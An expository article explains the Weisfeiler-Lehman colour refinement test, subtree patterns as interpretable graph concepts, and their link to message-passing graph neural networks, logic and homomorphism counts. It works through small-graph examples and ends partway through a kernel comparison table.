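# Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree patterns as interpretable graph concepts, and the link between message passing and the 1-WL test

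## Graphs, colour refinement and message-passing networks

A graph neural network is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. Chemists use such networks to predict a molecule's properties, such as whether it causes mutations, from its atoms and bonds. The predictions of a trained network depend on thousands of numerical weights, so explaining what it has learned first requires choosing a form for the explanation. A complete table of weights would be nearly useless to a chemist. A drawing of one molecule with a few bonds highlighted would be readable, but it would not show whether the same bonds matter in other molecules. A general rule, such as "the molecule has a nitrogen atom with two oxygen neighbours", can apply to many molecules, but stating it requires a vocabulary of structures.

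In explanation research, a concept is a unit of structure that recurs across many inputs and that a person can use to state an explanation. Stripes and wheels could be concepts for an image classifier, but single pixels could not. For a graph, a concept may be a subgraph, such as a ring of six atoms, or a tree-shaped pattern around one node. A concept is useful if a person can recognise it and the network's calculation depends on it, but meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee meeting the other.

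A candidate vocabulary for the most common kind of graph neural network comes from colour refinement, a much older procedure for telling graphs apart. It is also called the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Lehman test, or 1-WL.

### Graphs and isomorphism

A graph $G=(V,E)$ consists of a finite set $V$ of $n$ vertices and a set $E$ of $m$ edges, each an unordered pair of distinct vertices. The set $N(v)$ of neighbours of a vertex $v$ contains the vertices that share an edge with it, and the size of this set is the degree of $v$. Vertices may carry labels, such as the chemical element of an atom. In an unlabelled graph, all vertices start out alike.

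A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but repetitions count. We write multisets with double braces, so $\{\!\{a,a,b\}\!\}$ equals $\{\!\{a,b,a\}\!\}$ but differs from $\{\!\{a,b\}\!\}$. Multisets suit graphs because a vertex's neighbours have no order, and several of them may look the same.

Two graphs are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their vertices preserves labels and maps edges to edges and non-edges to non-edges. Isomorphic graphs are the same graph with the vertices renamed. Checking every matching is impractical even for small graphs, since two graphs of 15 vertices allow about 1.3 trillion. Stephen Unger, who described an isomorphism-testing program in *GIT* (1964), estimated that enumerating them might take a very fast computer 40 years. Much better general algorithms now exist. In *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*, Morris, Lipman and colleagues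 (2021) single out László Babai's 2016 algorithm, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of vertices $n$ but far more slowly than an exponential. 1-WL is simpler and needs less computation, but its result is sometimes inconclusive.

### The 1-WL algorithm

1-WL gives every vertex a colour and then refines the colours in rounds. At round 0 the colour $c^{(0)}(v)$ is the label of $v$, or one and the same colour everywhere if the graph has no labels. Each later round computes

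$$c^{(t+1)}(v)=\mathrm{Relabel}\Big(c^{(t)}(v),\ \{\!\{\,c^{(t)}(u) : u\in N(v)\,\}\!\}\Big).$$

The new colour thus depends on the vertex's own old colour and on the multiset of its neighbours' old colours. Relabel is any injective function, so equal inputs get equal new colours and different inputs get different ones. *Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels* (Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2011) describes an implementation that sorts the neighbours' colours into a string, puts the vertex's own colour in front, and looks the string up in a table. A string that is not yet in the table gets the next unused number. The numbers are arbitrary and only keep the names short, because without them each colour would contain all the earlier colours nested inside it. This nesting forms a tree, and *On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs* (2025) defines the colours as trees from the outset.

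Each vertex's new colour includes its old one, so two vertices with different colours in one round have different colours in every later round. Classes of equally coloured vertices can therefore split but never merge. The algorithm stops at the first round that splits no class, when the number of colours stays the same, because further rounds would only rename the classes. The resulting colouring is called the stable colouring.

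Every round before refinement stops adds at least one colour, and $n$ vertices can have at most $n$ colours, so at most $n-1$ rounds can split anything. Morris and colleagues report that Kiefer and McKay found infinite families of graphs that need all $n-1$ rounds. Each round handles each edge a constant number of times, so $h$ rounds on a graph with $m$ edges take $O(hm)$ time, and running a naive version to the end can take $O(nm)$. Cardon and Crochemore reduced this to $O(n+m\log n)$ in 1982, and Berkholz and colleagues later proved that no algorithm in a broad class, which includes all known ones, can improve on that bound.

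To compare two graphs, one runs the procedure on both at once with a shared table, so that a colour means the same thing in each. If a colour occurs more often in one graph than in the other after any round, the graphs are not isomorphic, because an isomorphism would match each vertex to one of the same colour. If every colour occurs equally often in both after every round, the graphs are 1-WL-equivalent and the test is inconclusive. They may be isomorphic, or they may differ in a way that does not affect the colours. For example, the test cannot distinguish a ring of six vertices from a pair of separate triangles. Every vertex in either graph has two neighbours, so all twelve keep the same colour, although only the ring is connected. Huang and Villar (2022), in *A Short Tutorial on the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test and Its Variants*, point out that the same is true of any two unlabelled graphs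 with the same number of vertices if every vertex in both has the same degree.

Such failures are rare among random graphs. Babai, Erdős and Selkow proved that 1-WL identifies all but a fraction of at most $n^{-1/7}$ of the graphs on $n$ vertices. This bound still permits 37% exceptions at a thousand vertices, but *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification* (Cai, Fürer and Immerman, 1992) cites a later bound of the form $c^{-n\log n/\log\log n}$, which shrinks faster than exponentially. Real graphs are not uniformly random, however, and molecules in particular contain many rings and repeated parts.

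Strictly speaking, 1-WL and colour refinement are different algorithms, because 1-WL also takes the colours of non-neighbours into account. This can matter for telling apart vertices within one graph, but the two are equally powerful for comparing whole graphs. Morris and colleagues, like most of the machine-learning literature, use the names interchangeably.

### A triangle with a tail

An example graph has four unlabelled vertices and the edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, so vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and vertex 4 is joined only to vertex 3.

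| Round | Vertices 1 and 2 | Vertex 3 | Vertex 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| 1 | $(a,\{\!\{a,a\}\!\})\to b$ | $(a,\{\!\{a,a,a\}\!\})\to c$ | $(a,\{\!\{a\}\!\})\to d$ |
| 2 | $(b,\{\!\{b,c\}\!\})\to e$ | $(c,\{\!\{b,b,d\}\!\})\to f$ | $(d,\{\!\{c\}\!\})\to g$ |

Round 1 produces three classes, {1,2}, {3} and {4}. Round 2 renames the classes but splits none of them, so the algorithm stops. More rounds could never separate vertices 1 and 2, because swapping them leaves the graph unchanged.

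Verbitsky (2018) remarks in *The Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension and the Speed of Color Stabilization* that when all vertices start with the same colour, a vertex's colour after round 1 carries the same information as its degree. Shervashidze and colleagues and Cai and colleagues therefore save a round by starting unlabelled graphs from their vertex degrees. This gives the same stable classes but shifts the round numbers by one, which is easy to miss when comparing papers.

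A ring of four vertices has the same number of vertices and edges as the triangle with a tail. In round 1 all of the ring's vertices get the colour $b$, while the triangle with a tail has two vertices of colour $b$, one of $c$ and one of $d$. The colour counts differ, so one round is enough to show that the graphs are not isomorphic.

### Origins

The procedure is older than its name. Unger's program combined several ways of narrowing down the search for an isomorphism, and one of them, Extend, was already a form of colour refinement. In 1965 H. L. Morgan published a method for giving each molecule a unique identifier, which the Chemical Abstracts Service used to index compounds. In part of the method, each atom starts with its degree, and each round replaces an atom's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, until the number of different values stops growing. *Lecture Notes on Verifying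 Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites Morgan for colour refinement itself, but his rule is a related, weaker one. Morris and colleagues observe that it ignores atom and bond types, discards the atom's own previous value, and loses information in the summing. For example, the triangle with a tail has degrees 2, 2, 3 and 1, and one round of Morgan's rule turns them into 5, 5, 5 and 3. Vertex 3 started with a different value from vertices 1 and 2 but now has the same one, whereas 1-WL can never undo a distinction in this way.

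Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published their method in a Soviet journal in 1968. According to Weisstein's *Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*, it refined colours on ordered pairs of vertices, so it was the version now called two-dimensional. Cai and colleagues later introduced the vertex version as an old basic idea under the name of naive vertex classification, and proposed calling it the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Lehman method. Leman preferred the spelling "Leman", but much of the machine learning literature uses "Lehman", following the papers that brought the algorithm into the field.

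Those papers began in 2009, when Nino Shervashidze and Karsten Borgwardt used 1-WL to measure the similarity of two graphs by counting the colours they share. Such methods, called graph kernels, were the main approach to learning on graphs for several years. But their features are fixed in advance, and two neighbourhoods either match exactly or count as unrelated. Graph neural networks replaced the fixed colours with vectors that training can adjust.

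### Message-passing networks

In a message-passing network every vertex $v$ holds a vector of numbers $h_v^{(t)}$, its embedding after layer $t$. The first vector, $h_v^{(0)}$, encodes the vertex's label or other known features. Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, give the general layer as

$$h_v^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{UPD}_t\Big(h_v^{(t)},\ \mathrm{AGG}_t\big(\{\!\{\,h_u^{(t)} : u\in N(v)\,\}\!\}\big)\Big).$$

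AGG, the aggregation, condenses the neighbours' vectors into one summary that does not depend on their order, typically a sum, mean or maximum. UPD, the update, combines the summary with the vertex's own vector. Both contain weights that training adjusts. If the task concerns single vertices, the last embeddings feed straight into the prediction. If it concerns the whole graph, a readout first combines all the vertex embeddings into one vector,

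$$h_G=\mathrm{READOUT}\big(\{\!\{\,h_v^{(T)} : v\in V\,\}\!\}\big),$$

where $T$ is the number of layers. As no step depends on how the vertices are numbered, isomorphic graphs always get the same output.

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues introduced the framework and its name in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), where they noted that at least eight existing models had this form. Their version sums "messages" from a vertex's neighbours, and each message can depend on the neighbour, the receiving vertex and the edge between them (the type of bond, for example). They tested variants on about 130,000 small organic molecules, predicting 13 properties. For 11 of these, the predictions matched the reference calculations to within the accuracy that chemists aim for.

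Two particular layers recur throughout the literature. The older is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*:

$$h_v^{(t+1)}=\sigma\Bigg(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}\;h_u^{(t)}\,W^{(t)}\Bigg).$$

Here $\tilde d_v$ is the degree of $v$ plus one, $W^{(t)}$ is a trainable weight matrix, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The vertex counts as one of its own neighbours, so aggregation and update happen in a single step. If every vertex of the triangle with a tail has feature 1 and the weight is 1, one layer gives about 0.96 for vertices 1 and 2, 1.18 for vertex 3 and 0.85 for vertex 4, which groups the vertices into the same classes as 1-WL.

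The other is the graph isomorphism network, or GIN, which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, designed with 1-WL in mind:

$$h_v^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(t)}\big)\,h_v^{(t)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(t)}\Big).$$

MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network. The number $\epsilon$, fixed or trainable, gives the vertex's own vector a different weight from its neighbours' vectors, so that the sum can distinguish them. To represent the whole graph, GIN applies a readout at every layer and concatenates the results, because embeddings from early layers sometimes generalise better than those from late ones.

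With $\epsilon=0$, all features equal to 1 and an MLP that returns its input unchanged, the first GIN layer gives the triangle with a tail the values 3, 3, 4 and 2, and the second gives 10, 10, 12 and 6. The classes are again those of 1-WL. After the first layer, a sum readout gives 12 both for this graph and for the four-vertex ring, which has 3 at every vertex. One layer of this GIN with a sum readout therefore fails to separate two graphs that one round of 1-WL separates. After the second layer the sums differ, at 38 and 36. A suitable MLP would separate the graphs after one layer by transforming the values before the readout adds them up.

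Xu and colleagues write GCN with a plain mean over the vertex and its neighbours, instead of the square-root weights in Kipf and Welling's original formula. The mean of any number of ones is one, so in the example above the plain mean leaves all four vertices identical, while the original formula separates them into three classes. The results Xu and colleagues prove about networks that take means therefore do not automatically apply to GCN as Kipf and Welling defined it.

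### One round beside one layer

The two procedures line up almost term by term.

| | One round of 1-WL | One message-passing layer |
|---|---|---|
| Each vertex holds | a colour | a vector |
| Starting point | label, or one colour for all | feature vector |
| From the neighbours | the multiset of their colours | an order-free summary of their vectors |
| Combination with the vertex's own state | injective relabelling | update function with trained weights |
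| Description of the whole graph | how often each colour occurs | readout |
| End | when no class splits | after a number of layers chosen beforehand |

Kipf and Welling wrote in an appendix that GCN is, "loosely speaking", a trainable generalisation of 1-WL. The comparison is loose because their statement of 1-WL applies the relabelling to the sum of the neighbours' colours, which is the same for neighbours coloured 1 and 3 as for two neighbours coloured 2. Xu and colleagues used the full multiset of colours and proved that message passing can never separate two graphs that 1-WL does not separate, and that with the right functions it can separate every pair that 1-WL does.

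The differences between the two columns of the table matter for explanation. Relabelling in 1-WL is injective by definition, whereas a trained layer may map different neighbourhoods to the same vector, either because its aggregation discards information or because telling them apart did not help in training. Two colours are also either equal or different, while a network can place similar neighbourhoods close together, which Xu and colleagues count as an advantage of networks over the test. Networks used in practice also tend to have few layers. On the three citation graphs on which Kipf and Welling varied the depth, two or three layers worked best. The output of such a network at a vertex can depend only on the vertex's colour after three or four rounds of 1-WL. Each layer accounts for one round, and there is one more because the weights in a GCN layer already contain the neighbours' degrees,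 which 1-WL needs a round to work out.

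## What each colour describes

In the triangle with a tail, the colour $g$ is short for $(d,\{\!\{c\}\!\})$. Replacing $c$ and $d$ with their own table entries leaves only the starting colour $a$, arranged in a tree. This tree is the subtree pattern that $g$ stands for.

### Unfolding a vertex

Let $T_t(v)$ denote the subtree pattern of height $t$ at a vertex $v$. At height 0, it is a single node with the label of $v$. At height $t+1$, it has a root with the label of $v$ and, below it, one copy of $T_t(u)$ for every neighbour $u$ of $v$. This section uses "node" for trees and "vertex" for graphs because one vertex can give rise to many nodes.

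Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018), in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*, describe the same tree in terms of walks. It contains every walk of up to $t$ steps that starts at $v$, including walks that turn straight back or go round a ring several times. Each visit to a vertex creates a new node, so the pattern has no cycles even if the graph has many.

In the triangle with a tail, vertex 4 has vertex 3 as its only neighbour, so its pattern of height 1 is a root with one child. At height 2, that child has three leaves below it, one for each neighbour of vertex 3. These neighbours are 1, 2 and 4, so vertex 4 appears again two levels below itself. In general, a vertex with $d$ neighbours reappears $d$ times on level 2, because each neighbour has it as a neighbour. The pattern does not show this repetition, because its nodes carry the vertices' labels but not their numbers. In an unlabelled graph,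 the three leaves therefore look alike.

Patterns also grow quickly. At height 3, the pattern of vertex 4 has ten nodes, although the graph has only four vertices. If every vertex of a graph has three neighbours, a pattern of height 3 has 40 nodes, and each further level has three times as many nodes as the one above it. This is one reason patterns are hard to show to people.

*A generalized Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel* (Schulz, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) calls these trees unfolding trees. Other work calls them tree-walks, views or computation trees. *Fast subtree kernels on graphs* (Shervashidze and Borgwardt) measures height by counting the levels of nodes rather than the steps between them, so its heights are one larger than those used here.

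### Equal colours mean equal patterns

Two patterns are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their nodes maps root to root, keeps every child below its parent and preserves labels. Two vertices $v$ and $w$, in the same graph or in different ones, have the same 1-WL colour after $t$ rounds exactly when $T_t(v)$ and $T_t(w)$ are isomorphic.

The proof goes by induction on $t$. At $t=0$ both the colour and the pattern are just the label. Suppose the claim holds for $t$, and let $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after $t+1$ rounds. Relabelling is injective, so after $t$ rounds $v$ and $w$ had the same colour and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. Since $v$ and $w$ had the same colour, they have the same label. Since the multisets agree, we can pair each neighbour of $v$ with a neighbour of $w$ that had the same colour after $t$ rounds. By assumption, the patterns of height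 $t$ at the two members of each pair are isomorphic. These patterns are exactly the branches below the two roots, so combining the isomorphisms and mapping root to root gives an isomorphism from $T_{t+1}(v)$ to $T_{t+1}(w)$.

For the other direction, suppose that $T_{t+1}(v)$ and $T_{t+1}(w)$ are isomorphic. The isomorphism pairs up the branches below the roots, so by the induction hypothesis the neighbours of $v$ and $w$ had the same multiset of colours after $t$ rounds. Cutting the lowest level off both trees leaves $T_t(v)$ and $T_t(w)$, which are also isomorphic, so $v$ and $w$ had the same colour after $t$ rounds. The relabelling therefore has the same inputs for both nodes and gives them the same colour in round $t+1$.

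Dell and colleagues trace the correspondence to Dana Angluin, who studied networks of identical processors in 1980. *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic* (Krebs and Verbitsky, 2014) proves it for a smaller tree, which excludes walks that go straight back along the edge they have just used. This removes the leaf that repeats vertex 4 from that vertex's height-2 tree. The proof is harder because the branch below a neighbour is no longer that neighbour's own tree, but the smaller trees still match exactly when the colours do. The extra nodes in the full pattern therefore simplify the recursion without adding information.

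Krebs and Verbitsky also settled how tall the trees must be to distinguish vertices. Within a single graph of $n$ vertices, height $n-1$ is enough, because no later round of 1-WL splits a class. Height $n$ is not always enough for vertices in two different graphs of that size, which answers a question from Nancy Norris. Agreement up to height $2n-1$ is always enough, but Krebs and Verbitsky constructed pairs of graphs in which two vertices agree up to height $2n-16\sqrt n$ and differ later. For graphs with a thousand vertices each, that height is 1,494. A three-layer network cannot detect such late differences, so only the low patterns matter for explaining it.

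### What a pattern fixes

Despite its name, a subtree pattern need not be a piece of the graph. An ordinary subtree is a connected, cycle-free part of a graph that uses each vertex once. The height-2 pattern of vertex 4 has five nodes, so it cannot be a subtree of a graph with four vertices. A pattern is also not an induced subgraph, which is a set of vertices together with all the edges between them. Vertices 1, 2 and 3 induce a triangle, which no tree can contain.

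A pattern also contains less information than the neighbourhood within $t$ steps, the part of the graph at distance $t$ or less from the vertex. The neighbourhood determines the pattern, because every walk of $t$ steps from the vertex stays inside it, but different neighbourhoods can give the same pattern. In a ring of six vertices, the neighbourhood within two steps of any vertex is a path of five vertices, while in a separate triangle it is the whole triangle. Both give the same height-2 pattern, a root with two children that have two leaves each.

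For explanation, the most important distinction is between a pattern and a motif, which is a small structure that a graph contains. A nitro group is a motif made of a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms and to the rest of the molecule. Saying that a molecule contains one doesn't specify the rest of the molecule, whereas a pattern lists every neighbour of every node above its lowest level. If the nitrogen is bonded to a carbon atom, its height-1 pattern has two oxygen leaves and a carbon leaf. If the group is attached to another nitrogen instead, the pattern is different. At height 2, the pattern also includes the carbon's other neighbours. Leaving out hydrogen and allowing only carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, the carbon can have up to three more neighbours, in as many as 20 combinations. "Has a nitro group" is therefore a union of many patterns, and every further level splits them again.

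This rigidity can be useful. Shervashidze and Borgwardt describe MUTAG, a benchmark for predicting whether molecules cause mutations in bacteria, as a set of 188 nitro compounds. If every molecule contains a nitro group, the group's presence cannot separate the classes, but the number of groups or their surroundings might. However, near matches are not counted, and Schulz and colleagues report that most vertices typically have a unique pattern at very small heights.

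An older method by Ramon and Gärtner comes closer to the idea of containing a motif, because it compares two vertices by matching subsets of their neighbours and can leave some neighbours unmatched. Shervashidze and Borgwardt give its runtime for a pair of graphs as $O(n^2h4^d)$, where $h$ is the height and $d$ the largest degree, compared with $O(hm)$ for 1-WL, which matches neighbours exactly. The first bound quadruples each time $d$ increases by one.

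### Two lookalikes

Vertex 1 of the triangle with a tail lies on a triangle. Its height-2 pattern is a root with two children, where the child for vertex 2 has two leaves and the child for vertex 3 has three. The graph with six vertices and the edges $xy$, $xz$, $yy'$, $zz_1$ and $zz_2$ has no cycle, but its vertex $x$ has the same height-2 pattern. The neighbours of $x$ are $y$ and $z$, those of $y$ are $x$ and $y'$, and those of $z$ are $x$, $z_1$ and $z_2$.

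One more level separates the two, because $y'$ has a single neighbour, while both neighbours of vertex 2 have at least two. But a larger acyclic graph can match the taller pattern. The six-vertex graph is the slim tree of Krebs and Verbitsky for vertex 1, cut off at depth 2. Cutting it off at depth $t$ instead gives an acyclic graph whose root has the same pattern of height $t$ as vertex 1, since a walk of $t$ steps can reach the cut only with its last step. So no single pattern of any height proves that its root lies on a cycle, or even that the graph has one. Other vertices do distinguish the two graphs, since the six-vertex graph has three vertices of degree 1 and the triangle with a tail has only one.

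In the other example, no vertex's pattern distinguishes the two graphs. The first is a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3 and a tail 4 attached to vertex 3. The second is a six-cycle with vertices numbered 1, 2, 3, 1′, 2′ and 3′ in order, a tail 4 attached to vertex 3, and a tail 4′ attached to the opposite vertex, 3′. In the second graph, vertex 3 has the neighbours 2, 1′ and 4. Erasing the primes gives 2, 1 and 4, which are the neighbours of vertex 3 in the first graph. The same holds at all eight vertices. Unfolding a vertex and its namesake therefore produces the same branches at every step, so their patterns agree at every height. Even the complete pattern of vertex 1 does not show whether it lies on a cycle of three vertices or six.

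A covering map matches the neighbours of each vertex one to one with the neighbours of its image, as the map that erases the primes does. Krebs and Verbitsky give the example of a six-cycle that covers a triangle. They also prove that if two connected graphs, each with at most $n$ vertices, share even one colour after $2n-1$ rounds, then every colour in either graph also occurs in the other, and some third graph covers both.

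1-WL compares graphs by how often each colour occurs. Every colour occurs twice as often in the eight-vertex graph as in the triangle with a tail, so 1-WL distinguishes the two graphs. The eight-vertex graph is 1-WL-equivalent to two separate copies of the triangle with a tail, because their colour counts are the same.

In the strict sense, 1-WL counts non-neighbours as well as neighbours. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, points out that the extra counting never changes the classes within one graph but can separate vertices of different graphs. For two rings of different lengths, colour refinement gives all vertices the same colour in every round, while strict 1-WL separates the vertices of one ring from those of the other after one round.

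### A colour as a formula

The information a colour gives about a vertex can be written as a logical formula as well as a tree. The right language for these formulas is graded modal logic. Its formulas are built from labels using "not", "and", "or" and one further construction, $\Diamond^{\ge k}\varphi$, which is true at a vertex if at least $k$ of its neighbours satisfy $\varphi$. The depth of a formula is the number of these constructions nested inside one another. We write $\Diamond^{=k}\varphi$ for "exactly $k$ neighbours satisfy $\varphi$", which is short for "at least $k$ and not at least $k+1$", and $\top$ for a statement that is true at every vertex.

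In the triangle with a tail, vertex 3 has the colour $f$ after two rounds. Written as a formula, $f$ is

$$\Diamond^{=3}\top\ \wedge\ \Diamond^{=2}\big(\Diamond^{=2}\top\big)\ \wedge\ \Diamond^{=1}\big(\Diamond^{=1}\top\big).$$

In words, the vertex has exactly three neighbours, of which two have exactly two neighbours and one has exactly one. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* shows how to build the formula for any colour, adding one level of depth per round. The formula for a colour after $t$ rounds combines the formula for the vertex's previous colour, a clause for each colour among the neighbours that states how many of them have it, and a clause that rules out neighbours of any other colour.

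Grohe proves that two vertices have the same colour after $t$ rounds exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of depth at most $t$. If the colours differ, the formula for one of them is true at one vertex and false at the other. If the colours are the same, induction on $t$ shows that the vertices satisfy the same formulas. Take a formula $\Diamond^{\ge k}\psi$ of depth $t$. By the induction hypothesis, $\psi$ has the same truth value at all vertices that had the same colour after $t-1$ rounds, so it holds for all neighbours of a given colour or for none. Both vertices have equally many neighbours of each of these colours, so they have equally many neighbours that satisfy $\psi$.

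Formulas can be vaguer than colours, which makes the logic a convenient place to put motifs. With element symbols as labels, a nitro group's nitrogen atom satisfies

$$\mathrm{N}\ \wedge\ \Diamond^{\ge 2}\big(\mathrm{O}\wedge\neg\Diamond^{\ge 2}\top\big),$$

which describes a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours that have no neighbour besides it. The formula has depth 2, so the colour after two rounds decides whether it holds. It is true for some colours and false for the rest, and listing the colours for which it is true gives the union of patterns from above.

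Otto (2019) proves the general version in *Graded modal logic and counting bisimulation*. Given a finite set of labels, a maximum depth and a maximum number $c$ up to which formulas may count, every formula within these limits is equivalent to an "or" of finitely many characteristic formulas, no two of which can hold at the same vertex. If no vertex has more than $c$ neighbours, which is true of molecules for a suitable small $c$, each characteristic formula describes a single colour. Without a limit on counting, the list of characteristic formulas could be infinite, because "at least $k$ neighbours" means something different for every $k$.

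Quantifiers in graded modal logic range only over a vertex's neighbours, which suits descriptions of single colours. Comparing whole graphs requires quantifiers that range over all vertices. Cai, Fürer and Immerman showed that two graphs are 1-WL-equivalent exactly when they satisfy the same sentences of first-order logic with counting and only two variables. One such sentence, "There are at least five vertices", separates the triangle with a tail from its eight-vertex lookalike, although no graded modal formula separates vertex 3 in one from vertex 3 in the other. Whether a message-passing network can compute a given formula is a separate question.

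### Colour counts as counts of trees

1-WL-equivalence can also be described by counting homomorphisms, without using colours or rounds. A homomorphism from a graph $F$ to a graph $G$ maps the vertices of $F$ to those of $G$ so that every edge goes to an edge and any labels are preserved. Unlike an isomorphism, it may send several vertices to the same vertex. Let $\mathrm{Hom}(F,G)$ be the number of these maps. A single vertex has $n$ homomorphisms into an unlabelled graph with $n$ vertices, and a single edge has $2m$ into a graph with $m$ edges, because it can map onto each edge in two directions. A path of three vertices has one homomorphism for every choice of a middle vertex and an ordered pair of its neighbours, which may coincide. There are therefore $2^2+2^2+3^2+1^2=18$ homomorphisms into the triangle with a tail and $4\cdot 2^2=16$ into the ring of four, so counting homomorphisms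 from this small tree distinguishes the two graphs.

László Lovász proved that two graphs are isomorphic if every graph $F$ has equally many homomorphisms into both. Two graphs are 1-WL-equivalent exactly when these counts match for every tree $F$. Zdeněk Dvořák proved this in 2010, and Dell and colleagues gave another proof in 2018.

To see why colours determine the counts, choose a root for a tree $T$ of depth $d$ and send it to a vertex $v$. The children of the root must then go to neighbours of $v$, their children to neighbours of those, and so on. Every path down the tree becomes a walk from $v$, so the homomorphisms that send the root to $v$ correspond one to one to the ways of mapping $T$ level by level into the pattern $T_d(v)$. Their number depends only on this pattern. If $N_P(G)$ is the number of vertices of $G$ with pattern $P$, and $M(T,P)$ is the number of level-by-level maps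 from $T$ to $P$, then

$$\mathrm{Hom}(T,G)=\sum_{P} M(T,P)\,N_P(G),$$

where the sum runs over the patterns of height $d$. Graphs with equal pattern counts therefore have equal tree counts.

The converse requires solving these equations for the numbers $N_P(G)$. At depth 1 this is school algebra. Each pattern is a root with $k$ leaves, and a tree that consists of a root with $j$ leaves maps into it in $k^j$ ways, so

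$$\mathrm{Hom}(T,G)=\sum_k k^j N_k(G),$$

where $N_k(G)$ is the number of vertices with $k$ neighbours. For the triangle with a tail, $j=1,2,3$ gives 8, 18 and 44. No vertex of a four-vertex graph has more than three neighbours, so there are three equations for $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$, and their only solution is $N_1=1$, $N_2=2$ and $N_3=1$. The tree counts have returned the degrees.

For greater depths, Dell and colleagues split each level-by-level map from $T$ to $P$ into two steps, first from $T$ onto the map's image and then from the image into $P$ as a subtree. The image is a tree no larger than $T$ or $P$. With the trees in order of size, the table of values $M(T,P)$ is therefore the product of two triangular tables with no zeros on their diagonals, both of which are invertible. Because there are infinitely many trees, the sums involved might not be finite, so the proof considers only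 trees whose nodes have no more neighbours than the size of the graphs allows.

Running 1-WL therefore answers a question about infinitely many trees in nearly linear time. Dell and colleagues note that every algorithm known in 2018 took quadratic time to compute $\mathrm{Hom}(T,G)$ for a single given tree. Trees of height at most $n-1$ suffice, but they may need very many vertices. Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth (2026), in *An Almost-tight Size Lower Bound for Bounded Treewidth Homomorphism-Distinguishability*, cite a bound by Seppelt that guarantees a distinguishing tree with $2^{O(n^2)}$ vertices. They prove that the analogous graphs for the $k$-dimensional test must sometimes be exponentially large, but only for $k\ge 3$, so their result does not show that trees must be so large.

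A subtree pattern consists of walks, but it also records where they branch. Dell and colleagues show two graphs that have the same number of homomorphisms from every path but different numbers from some tree. Homomorphisms from a path correspond to walks, so counting the walks of each length is weaker than 1-WL.

Homomorphism counts differ from subgraph counts because a homomorphism can map several vertices to the same vertex. A path of three vertices, for example, has two homomorphisms into a single edge, although the edge contains no such path. *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (2018) uses a result of Lovász that the number of copies of $F$ in a graph is a function of the homomorphism counts of $F$ and of every graph obtained from $F$ by merging non-adjacent vertices. For a path of three vertices, the only such graph is an edge, so the triangle with a tail contains $(18-8)/2=5$ of these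 paths. Since the path and the edge are both trees, 1-WL-equivalent graphs always contain equally many paths of three vertices. Merging the ends of a path of four vertices, however, gives a triangle, which is not a tree. The ring of six contains six paths of four vertices and the pair of separate triangles contains none, yet every tree with $k$ edges has $6\cdot 2^k$ homomorphisms into either graph. 1-WL can therefore fail to distinguish graphs that contain different numbers of copies of a motif, even when the motif is a tree.

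## Counting subtree patterns as features

The 1-WL test checks only whether two graphs have the same colour counts. Learning from graphs requires a measure of how similar two graphs are, because two different molecules with the same effect on bacteria will rarely be 1-WL-equivalent, even if they share many local structures. The colour counts can also provide this measure.

Let $N_P(G)$ again be the number of vertices of $G$ with subtree pattern $P$. The pattern-count vector $\phi^{(h)}(G)$ has one entry, $N_P(G)$, for every pattern $P$ of height 0 to $h$ that occurs in the data. Shervashidze and Borgwardt measured the similarity of two graphs by the inner product of their vectors,

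$$k^{(h)}(G,G')=\phi^{(h)}(G)\cdot\phi^{(h)}(G')=\sum_{i=0}^{h}\ \sum_{P\text{ of height }i}N_P(G)\,N_P(G').$$

This is the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel. In machine learning, a kernel is a similarity function that equals an inner product of feature vectors, and some classifiers need no other information about the data.

The counts at height $h$ determine the counts at all lower heights, because every colour contains the earlier colours of its vertex. The vector still includes the lower counts because they record partial agreement. Without them, two vertices whose patterns agree up to height 2 and differ at height 3 would count as having nothing in common.

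### A worked comparison

The three-leaf star has a centre joined to three other vertices, with no other edges. Like the triangle with a tail, it has four vertices, one of which has three neighbours. In the table, $a$ to $g$ are the colours from the earlier example, and $s$ is the colour of the star's centre after round 2.

| Round | Colour | Triangle with a tail | Star | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
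| 0 | $a$ | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | $b$ (two neighbours) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $c$ (three neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $d$ (one neighbour) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | $e$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $f$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $g$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | $s$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

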